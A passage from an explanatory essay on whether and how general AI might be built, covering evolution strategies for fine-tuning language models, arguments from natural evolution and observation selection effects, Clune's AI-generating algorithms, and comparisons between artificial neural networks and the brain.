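A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. With 1,000 trials and a billion weights, the cosine is 0.001, an angle of about 89.94 degrees. Getting within 45 degrees of the gradient would take about a billion trials for a single step. The same limit also follows from a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), which gives the expected squared error of the estimated gradient as (n + 1)/m times the squared length of the true gradient.

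Measurements on a smaller network fit the formula reasonably well. Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley trained a network of about three million weights to recognise handwritten digits. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), they report a correlation of 3.9% between the evolution strategy's steps and the true gradient. The formula gives that figure for about 4,600 trials per step, and researchers at the time used populations in the thousands. Backpropagation calculates all n components of the gradient on a batch of data with roughly as much computation as a few trials. This is the main reason engineers train large networks by gradient descent.

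### Thirty trials for billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to eight billion weights with only 30 trials per step. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The result was surprising because, for eight billion weights and 30 trials, the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.00006. The team included Miikkulainen, one of the inventors of NEAT.

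Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The team compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses gradient descent to make the better-than-average ones more likely. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings. With the evolution strategy, one model with three billion weights went from 10.0% to 60.5%.

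Later studies did not reproduce the evolution strategy's large margin over GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four sets of problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Both teams trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues got at most 14.8% with GRPO, whereas Abdi and colleagues got 56.4%, so the original comparison probably used a weak version of GRPO. But the evolution strategy also scored higher in the second study, reaching 53.0%, up from 37.3% in the first. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the evolution strategy slightly ahead of GRPO on all four of their tasks when they ran it for 300 steps. The two methods seem to be roughly equal on problems like these, which is still far better than the cosine would suggest.

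Other researchers have made the trials faster. Normally, each trial needs its own altered copy of the weights, and a graphics chip spends most of its time moving those numbers around. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL, which creates each change to a table of weights by multiplying a random column by a random row. A table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights then needs only 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. After 12 hours on 32 graphics chips, a model with 14 billion weights had improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 contest.

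EGGROLL tests each random change twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi dropped the second test and compared each trial with the average of the others. After the same training time, a model with eight billion weights scored 14.1 points higher on school mathematics problems with their version than with EGGROLL, and a model with 14 billion weights scored 7.9 points higher.

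### Why it works anyway

The usual explanation is that nearly all the useless directions are also harmless. When Dailey and colleagues add curvature to their straight slope, the expected improvement from one step becomes, leaving out some corrections,

α‖g‖ − (α²/2m) × tr(Q)

The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient, whose steepness is ‖g‖. The second is the penalty for moving in all the other directions. Q describes how sharply the reward falls as the weights move, and tr(Q) adds up this curvature over every direction. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. If the reward is almost flat in most directions, tr(Q) stays small even for billions of weights, and 30 trials may be enough to make the penalty negligible. With 30 trials, each step in a model with seven billion weights moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

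Dailey and colleagues found that, for long stretches of training, all 30 altered models did worse than the model they came from, yet the combined step improved it. Ordinary selection would have failed during these stretches because there was no better model to select. The random changes were large enough to do damage, but some did less damage than others, and those differences provided the information needed to improve the model. Much smaller changes did sometimes produce a better model, but training with them made less progress because measurement noise hid the differences between trials.

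Flat directions have some independent support. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already shown that adjusting a small number of combinations of weights could work as well as adjusting all the weights. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that a few sharply curved directions account for most of the improvement, and that their number does not grow in proportion to the model's size. They infer this from how training behaves and did not measure the curvature in full, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

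In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola propose that large trained models are surrounded by variants that are better at particular tasks. Their method makes random changes to the weights, keeps the best variants and lets them vote on each answer, and it is competitive with standard fine-tuning. The replication in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found such variants for 12 of 18 models on a set of school mathematics problems. However, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues matched or beat the gains on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights, by adding a random bias to the model's outputs before selecting and voting. Much of the gain may therefore come from the voting.

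Some researchers doubt that 30 trials are enough. *Hyper-ES* (2026) uses the same geometry to argue that searching all the weights directly is ineffective and unstable, and recommends searching a much smaller space of promising directions. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes some failures of small populations to the step that turns rewards into Z scores. With two trials, the scores are always +1 and −1, no matter how much better one trial did than the other.

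A direction that is flat for one task may also be important for another. Hoy and colleagues show that most of the weights' movement under the evolution strategy is a random walk, which should cover a distance of about α√(nT/m) in T steps. With n = four billion weights, m = 30 trials and α = 0.00075, that is 87 after 100 steps on the first task and 173 after 400 steps on four tasks. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, whereas GRPO moved the weights by only 1.00 and 1.84. Over the four tasks, the evolution strategy's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose slightly. Abdi and colleagues likewise found that the score on a test of common sense dropped by about 10%, and that it kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown.

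All these language models had learned from huge amounts of text by gradient descent before the black-box search began. Sarkar and colleagues also evolved one from scratch, a small six-layer network that predicts text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 trials per step, it needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unfamiliar text (fewer is better). A network of a different design but the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent with equally large batches of text, needed 3.58. The evolved network took about 180 times as many hours of computing, so the method might make sense when hardware is plentiful and text is very scarce.

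## Does natural evolution show that machines can be made intelligent?

Natural evolution produced the human mind without a plan. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec concluded that engineers could do the same "in short order", just as people mastered flight after birds, bats and insects had shown it was possible. Artificial evolution has so far produced circuits, formulas and neural networks, but it has not come close to producing general intelligence from scratch.

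The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. Therefore, unless something like a disaster or a ban stops them, they will.

Premise 2 is plausible because people have foresight and evolution does not, so people should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did. Chalmers allows that someone might still resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help or needed an enormous amount of luck.

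"Before long" means within centuries here, and it is the hardest part to justify. Human brains show that a physical system can be intelligent. Evolution shows that a search with no understanding of intelligence can find such a system, which makes artificial intelligence look possible in principle. Whether people can carry out such a search, or find a shortcut, is a separate question.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution that machines will be made intelligent before long. The argument from problem difficulty takes evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not terribly hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some means. This requires an independent reason to trust the engineers, and anyone who trusts them enough doesn't need evolution as evidence. The argument from evolutionary algorithms holds that computers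 will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat the work of natural selection. Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, and the fact that it evolved on Earth is surprisingly poor evidence for that.

### Two universes

In one possible universe, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In another, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10^1000 ever produces them. If this second universe is large enough, it will still contain some civilisations. Their scientists will dig up the fossils of simpler ancestors and conclude that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, just as scientists in the first universe do. In both universes, every observer's home planet is one where evolution produced observers.

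This is called an observation selection effect. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. Someone who thought it equally likely that 1% or 90% of planets have sonar should now favour the higher figure by 90 to 1. Moravec's example of flight is like sonar, because people could have evolved on a planet without birds. But people would find human intelligence on their own planet however hard it was to evolve, so Moravec's analogy between flight and intelligence breaks down.

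### Can one's own existence be evidence?

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

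Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Everybody created after heads is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of those created after tails are, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at your room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

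SSA and SIA give very different results for the two universes. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives no reason to prefer either universe, since every such being in both finds that intelligence evolved. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the easy universe by about 10^1000, because that universe has that many times more observers. Even evidence favouring the hard universe by a trillion trillion to one would barely change this result.

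SIA would therefore justify keeping the assumption that intelligence is not too hard to evolve, but it has strange consequences. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny initial probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. It seems unwise to base a forecast about technology on a rule that can make the biological evidence almost irrelevant.

### Crows, octopuses and locks

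Under SSA, useful evidence comes from things that observers did not have to find on their planet, such as other clever animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

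This is called convergent evolution, and it suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's abilities is not extremely hard. It is weaker evidence about how hard the earlier and later steps were. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, which may by luck have had a design that could be extended. Eyes similarly evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. There may be a very hard step between crows and humans. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence for such a step, because humans took over the niche of dominant tool-user and drove the other hominids extinct.

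The timing of human evolution offers another clue. The economist Robin Hanson compares it to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour. The locks represent steps such as the origin of life, and the hour represents the period in which a planet is habitable. Some locks normally take minutes and others would take a million years, but people hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, the very hard locks all take about the same time, typically 12 to 18 minutes, because anyone who took much longer on one ran out of time. A "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the whole habitable period.

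Earth will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, which means that humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. If evolution has to complete n hard steps in order, then among planets that complete them all in time, the share that finish this early is about 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps and about 0.1% for thirty. Shulman concludes that there were probably no more than seven hard steps, and no more than one since the first primates.

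However, the formula limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would still fit Earth's timing. The physicist Brandon Carter even used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason for the typical time to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared early in Earth's history. Carter therefore inferred that it is much longer and that Earth was lucky.

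Even if Carter is right, that may not be bad news for engineers. If the lucky step was the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, they can ignore it, because they already have computers. If it was the basic design of the neuron or the last step to human thought, they might need to reproduce it. Convergent evolution and timing rule out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but not these.

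### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if intelligence was not especially hard to evolve, repeating the process would take a lot of computation, because a genetic algorithm has to score its candidates, and scoring a brain may mean simulating it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimate how many neurons there are in the world. If all 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10^25.

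Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means simulating these neurons a billion times faster than real time. Simulating one neuron for one second takes between one arithmetic operation, in very abstract models, and about 10^10, in very detailed ones. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom put the lower end at 10^31, a thousandth of what their own inputs imply. Even that figure was 10^15 times the speed of the best supercomputer of the time. Ordinary computers were then getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, so closing the gap at that rate would have taken a century.

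The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, it treats computing power as the main bottleneck and uses several biological comparisons to guess how much is needed. The most demanding is the "evolution anchor", which Ahuja and Schmidt describe as the amount of computation done by all animals. Cotra put it at about 10^41 operations. A year at 10^34 operations per second comes to 3 × 10^41, so the two estimates roughly agree if simulating neurons takes little computation.

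Training current AI takes far less computation than this. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used almost 10^27 operations to train Astra, about a hundred trillion (10^14) times fewer. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's figures for 2026. If every chip worked on the problem at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, they would take about 160 billion years.

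Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10^41 in about 20 years, but the energy supply would probably run short first. According to Internazionale, the energy needed for the largest runs doubles every year and may match New York's current consumption by 2030. After another 16 years of doubling, the runs would need about 65,000 times that much energy.

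Engineers might not have to match evolution's total computation, because evolution was a wasteful search for intelligence. Much of its selection went to other things, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 14 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure down to the size of Astra's training run, but nobody has a good way to choose among these numbers.

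These totals also omit what it would take to provide an environment. Natural evolution took place in the real world, whereas engineers would have to simulate a realistic world or find a simpler substitute. This difference might matter, because Thompson's evolved circuit exploited physical effects that a simulation of its digital logic would have left out. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which is plausible but untested at this scale.

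In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive. But the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence, is an upper limit only if evolution would usually succeed with that much computation. If it succeeds on one planet in a million, engineers who copied it faithfully should expect to need about a million runs.

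### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune seeks to keep what made evolution creative without needing "a planet-sized computer". An AI-generating algorithm would start simple and learn how to produce general intelligence, so researchers would not have to invent each component and work out how to combine them. He favors this approach mainly because learned systems have tended to replace hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers first tried to write whole programs by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let machine learning combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the features too, which worked better.

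Clune also argues that this is the only approach certain to work, because it has already worked on Earth. That claim is too strong, because evolution's success proves that such an algorithm can work but, given the selection effect, does not show that one usually will.

The programme has three parts, which Clune calls pillars. One is to search automatically for network architectures, the arrangements of a network's units and connections. By 2019, such searches had produced record results on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard tests of image recognition.

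Another is meta-learning, which means learning the learning algorithm. A program can practise on many tasks to find starting weights from which gradient descent learns a new task quickly. Alternatively, it can train a network that learns through its internal activity while its weights stay fixed. By the time of the paper's later revision, Clune's group had a method that could learn 600 tasks in sequence without the usual severe forgetting. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples is arguably meta-learning of the fixed-weight kind, and it emerged from training on text. But people designed GPT-3's architecture and wrote most of its training text, so it is at best a partial success for the programme.

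The remaining part, generating the environments in which an AI learns, had received the least work, and Clune thinks it is the hardest. Scoring candidates directly for intelligence would not help at the start, because they would all score equally badly, as bacteria would on an IQ test. An agent in a fixed world also runs out of things to learn. A program can play Go against itself forever without learning to drive or write poetry. Clune therefore wants algorithms that keep producing both new problems and agents that can solve them, much as gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs.

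A program called POET does this on a small scale. It starts with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it. Once the robot does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and gives each one a copy of the robot that does best there. Robots can also move between courses, which often helps when the robot already there is stuck with a poor way of walking. But POET can only generate obstacle courses of a particular kind, so running it longer won't teach a robot unrelated skills such as mathematics.

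Clune's group also built Generative Teaching Networks, which create training data for other networks. A student network learned to recognise real handwritten digits four times faster from the unrecognisable images they generated than from the standard training set. In principle, a Generative Teaching Network could create any environment, but somebody has to decide which environments are worth creating. Clune had ideas for scoring them but no settled answer. The later Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Clune helped develop, rewrites its own code but still relies on tests that people chose.

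Evolution is good evidence against the view that only an intelligent designer could produce intelligence. It also gives some support to the idea that the problem is manageable, mainly because intelligence also evolved in crows and octopuses, but it can't be used to predict when the problem will be solved. Moravec could make the evolutionary argument in 1976 from much the same premises, which are equally compatible with success after fifty years or five hundred. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it by 2040, and he regarded finding the right algorithms as the main obstacle.

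## How like the brain are artificial neural networks, and does it matter?

Repeating evolution's search may take too much computation, but engineers can study the brains it produced, and neural networks look like an attempt to copy them. If the networks work the way brains do, that is a reason to expect a large enough network to do what a brain does. People who expect general intelligence from neural networks need some other reason if the likeness is superficial.

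### What engineers took from the brain

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. When its input is strong enough, it fires, sending out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, saw that this "all-or-none" behaviour resembles the true and false of logic. Their idealised neuron fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes "and" if the threshold is two, because both inputs must be active, and "or" if the threshold is one. They proved that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, some network of these neurons behaves as the expression describes. The neurons couldn't learn, so a person had to work out how to connect them.

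The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted to know how a brain stores what it learns. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he described a "hypothetical nervous system" whose connections change with experience. In the simplest version, each connection has an adjustable weight, and after a wrong answer the program shifts the weights of the active inputs toward the right answer. This procedure always finds weights that work for every case, if any exist. But a single layer of adjustable weights can only separate cases with a straight line, or the equivalent in more dimensions, so it can't learn "one or the other but not both", which two layers of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can compute.

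Convolutional networks also drew on studies of the brain. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in cats' visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images. "Simple" cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and "complex" cells responded to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima stacked alternating layers of artificial units modelled on the two types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. These convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they learn each edge detector only once. A brain can't do this, because every synapse has its own strength. Engineers departed from biology when something else worked better, even in the design that owes most to it.

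### One step of learning

A modern unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A popular choice keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of units that work side by side, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Gradient descent changes each weight w by the rule

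w_new = w − η × ∂E/∂w

where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error rises as w increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

An example network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with all biases at zero. The input and the correct output are both 2. The first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit produces 0.5 × 2 = 1. The second weight is 3, and the output here is just the weighted total, 3 × 1 = 3. If E is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, it is ½ × (3 − 2)² = 0.5.

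Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. The output is too high by 1, so E rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The second weight is multiplied by the hidden unit's value of 1, so ∂E/∂w₂ = 1 × 1 = 1. The first weight is multiplied by the input, 2, and then by the second weight, 3, so ∂E/∂w₁ = 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. With η = 0.01, the second weight falls from 3 to 2.99 and the first from 0.5 to 0.44. The output is now 2.99 × 0.88, or about 2.63, and the error has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.2. Training a large network means repeating this for billions of weights on batch after batch of examples.

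### What a network could represent

In 1989 George Cybenko proved the best-known version of the universal approximation theorem. Let f be any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let ε be any error above zero, however small. Then there are a number of units N and a set of weights such that

|f(x) − Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε for every x in the region, with the sum running from i = 1 to N.

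Here σ is the function inside each hidden unit, wᵢ and bᵢ are that unit's weights and bias, and vᵢ is the weight on its output. Cybenko used an S-shaped σ, and others later showed that almost any non-polynomial function works. With a single input, two S-shaped units can combine to make a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can trace any smooth curve.

This theorem is about which weights exist, not how to find them, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to think networks can learn anything. N may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and gradient descent may never reach the right weights. The training examples also give the value of f only at certain points, and infinitely many functions pass through them. For instance, a network whose units turn negative totals into zero could learn to square every number from 0 to 10 almost perfectly, but its output eventually continues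 in a straight line, so it will be badly wrong about large enough numbers. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, so this ability alone is not a reason to expect intelligence.

### Differences of efficiency and of ability

Some differences between brains and neural networks affect only efficiency or speed, but others may prevent a network from doing something a person can do.

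The brain's use of spikes seems to be a matter of efficiency. An artificial unit usually passes on a number, often compared to a neuron's firing rate, whereas real neurons send separate pulses, or spikes, whose timing may also carry information. McCulloch and Pitts found that networks built on different assumptions about neurons could often compute the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. Real neurons are also more complicated than artificial units. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate one detailed simulation of a cortical neuron. An artificial brain would therefore need more computation, but it would not obviously be less capable.

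The difference in power use is even more clearly a matter of efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. Training GPT-3 took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, according to a published estimate. However, developers need to train a network only once and can then copy it as often as they like, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

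The learning rules differ too. In the backpropagation example above, the correction to the first weight depended on the value of the second. In the brain, no known mechanism carries the strengths of later connections back to a synapse, which probably changes mostly in response to the two neurons it joins and to chemical signals that spread widely. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) trained a vision network layer by layer, with a much simpler way of assigning credit for errors. This did not harm the network's fit to recordings from visual cortex, so the exact learning rule may not matter much, at least for early vision.

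Brains and artificial neural networks differ in their ability to keep learning. People learn on the job for decades, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in its current input, including saved notes, which helps somewhat but isn't the same as getting better with practice. Further training can add new skills, but it tends to damage old ones.

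Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained a network under conditions closer to childhood. They recorded eight American children at home, for a median of 960 days, and fed each child's recorded language to a network in chronological order. At the end of each simulated day, the network also replayed speech from earlier days, favoring recent ones. Brains seem to do something similar during sleep, and this replay was key to matching the children's progress. The result suggests that networks can learn continuously, at least on this scale.

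The same study gives unusually good figures for how much language a child hears. Each child's transcripts contained between 6 million and 27 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 400,000 times as much language as the child who heard the most. Starting with no knowledge of speech, Raviv and colleagues' network discovered units similar to the sounds of English and then learned thousands of words. But it learned only to predict each word's sequence of sounds, not what the word meant. The researchers also replaced the noisy household audio with clean synthetic speech.

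MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) describes another experiment, this one on word meaning, in which a network learned from 61 hours of video recorded by a camera worn by an Australian child called Sam. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours over a year and a half. Researchers at New York University paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 things adults said at the time. The network learned to match words to objects by making its representations of words and images more similar when they occurred together and less similar when they didn't.

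These results weaken the claim that children must be born knowing a lot about language, but neither network could hold a conversation. The data gap matters more for some tasks than for others. Where text is plentiful, needing 400,000 times as much only makes training more expensive. But for a rare disease or a new job, there may not be enough examples for an inefficient learner to learn the task.

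### Can networks predict brain activity?

The most impressive evidence that artificial neural networks resemble the brain comes from vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong, DiCarlo and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces. The researchers ran the same images through thousands of convolutional networks. For each site, they looked for the weighted sum of a network's outputs that best matched the site's responses to some of the images, then tested how well that sum predicted its responses to others.

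Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 for networks with random settings and 0.78 for networks the researchers had optimised for recognition. A larger network, also designed only for recognition, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the variation in the responses that wasn't noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. An imaginary observer that knew the category of every object predicted less, so the match didn't come only from the network and the neurons both distinguishing object categories.

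In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 43 language models and three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, reached nearly 100% of the "noise ceiling" on two datasets and 32% on the third. The ceiling estimates how well any model could do given the noise in the data. Even on the most reliable dataset, it was a correlation of only 0.32, so a model that reached it would account for about a tenth of the variation in the recorded signal.

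Models that were better at predicting the next word scored higher, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction. More recent work casts doubt on this. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models could predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but the layers that predicted it best were not the ones a prediction theory would suggest. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests a simpler explanation. Learning to predict words may just be a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain scans.

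Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained models, with random weights, scored well above chance. They thought this showed the importance of the architecture. But *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) traced the untrained models' scores in one dataset to sentence length and position.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies the strictest test so far. A model's features had to predict brain activity better than both simple facts, such as word timing, and decoys, such as random numbers or the same features shifted in time. The features beat the simple facts in 196 of 414 comparisons, but never beat both the simple facts and the decoys. After further tests, none of the 146 final comparisons counted as evidence of alignment.

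Jia checked whether brain recordings could match each other, because a test that nothing can pass would be useless. Repeated recordings in one dataset matched on all nine summary measures, but recordings from different people in another dataset failed to match. Nearly all of the 414 comparisons also came from a single dataset. This shows how easily a score can look meaningful when it isn't, but I would not read it as proof that language models are unlike brains.

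Vision scientists have had a similar argument. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that researchers choose models by how well they predict large datasets, instead of running experiments that change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis. Two systems can agree on thousands of ordinary photographs while using different clues. In a well-known 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually called it a cat, but standard networks tended to go by the texture and answer "elephant".

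Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept much of this but would keep deep learning and change the tasks, for example by training networks to understand scenes and prepare skilled actions. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks grow larger and more accurate. If so, the trend that Yamins and colleagues found, in which networks that recognized objects better also matched the brain better, does not continue indefinitely. The choice of layer may partly explain this. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that larger vision models matched brain signals better only when researchers used their intermediate layers, because the final layers had become too abstract.

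The standard scoring method can also miss differences between parts of the brain. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects, with three visual pathways. By the standard method, AlexNet matched the dorsal pathway, which helps guide movement, better than the ventral pathway, even though the ventral pathway specialises in objects. The correlations were 0.232 and 0.180. Untrained copies scored about half as much. Only a stricter comparison, based on separate components of the brain's responses, showed the closest match with the ventral pathway.

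Predicting how a brain will change is a more demanding test. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, report that optimising a network predicts changes in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex after object training. This is better evidence of a shared principle than another high score on a fixed set of images. Overall, the case that artificial neural networks resemble the brain is reasonably good for object recognition and weak for language, and it hardly addresses planning or reasoning.

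### "Brains are networks"

The short argument from brains to machines goes like this:

1. Brains are neural networks.
2. Brains are generally intelligent.
3. Therefore, neural networks can be generally intelligent.

Premise 1 is true if "neural network" means a large number of connected cells that signal to each other, but false if it means what engineers build, which is layers of simple units trained by backpropagation. The term must keep the same meaning throughout the argument, and with the broad meaning, the conclusion is about brain-like things in general, not the networks engineers build.

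Premise 2 is true of human brains, at least if AGI is defined by the human standard. But a fruit fly's brain is also a network of neurons, and it is not generally intelligent, so being a network is not enough. The human brain's general intelligence must come from its size, its wiring, the way it learns or something else that a fly's brain lacks. Nobody knows which of these an artificial network would have to share.

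The universal approximation theorem offers a partial repair. If everything a brain does over some period is a continuous function of its starting state and its inputs, then some artificial network could approximate that function as closely as anyone likes. This is a respectable argument that a generally intelligent network is possible, but it is no better than Barrat's argument from the Church–Turing thesis and has the same limits.

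Being unlike the brain is not a good argument against neural networks either. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. A machine that can do the range of things people can do is generally intelligent whether or not it works like a person. Lacking a particular ability, such as learning from a few days' experience, would count against it, and researchers can test for that directly without settling how brains work.

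### Closer copies

Some engineers think the way forward is to copy the brain more closely. Neuromorphic chips, for example, use artificial neurons that send spikes and consume little energy between them. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts, which is about 10,000 times more power per neuron than the human brain uses. Spikes make training harder. A small change in a weight usually has no effect unless it adds or removes a spike, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and engineers have to substitute a smooth approximation. Neuromorphic hardware may well reduce the energy needed to run an intelligent system, but it doesn't make a system intelligent.

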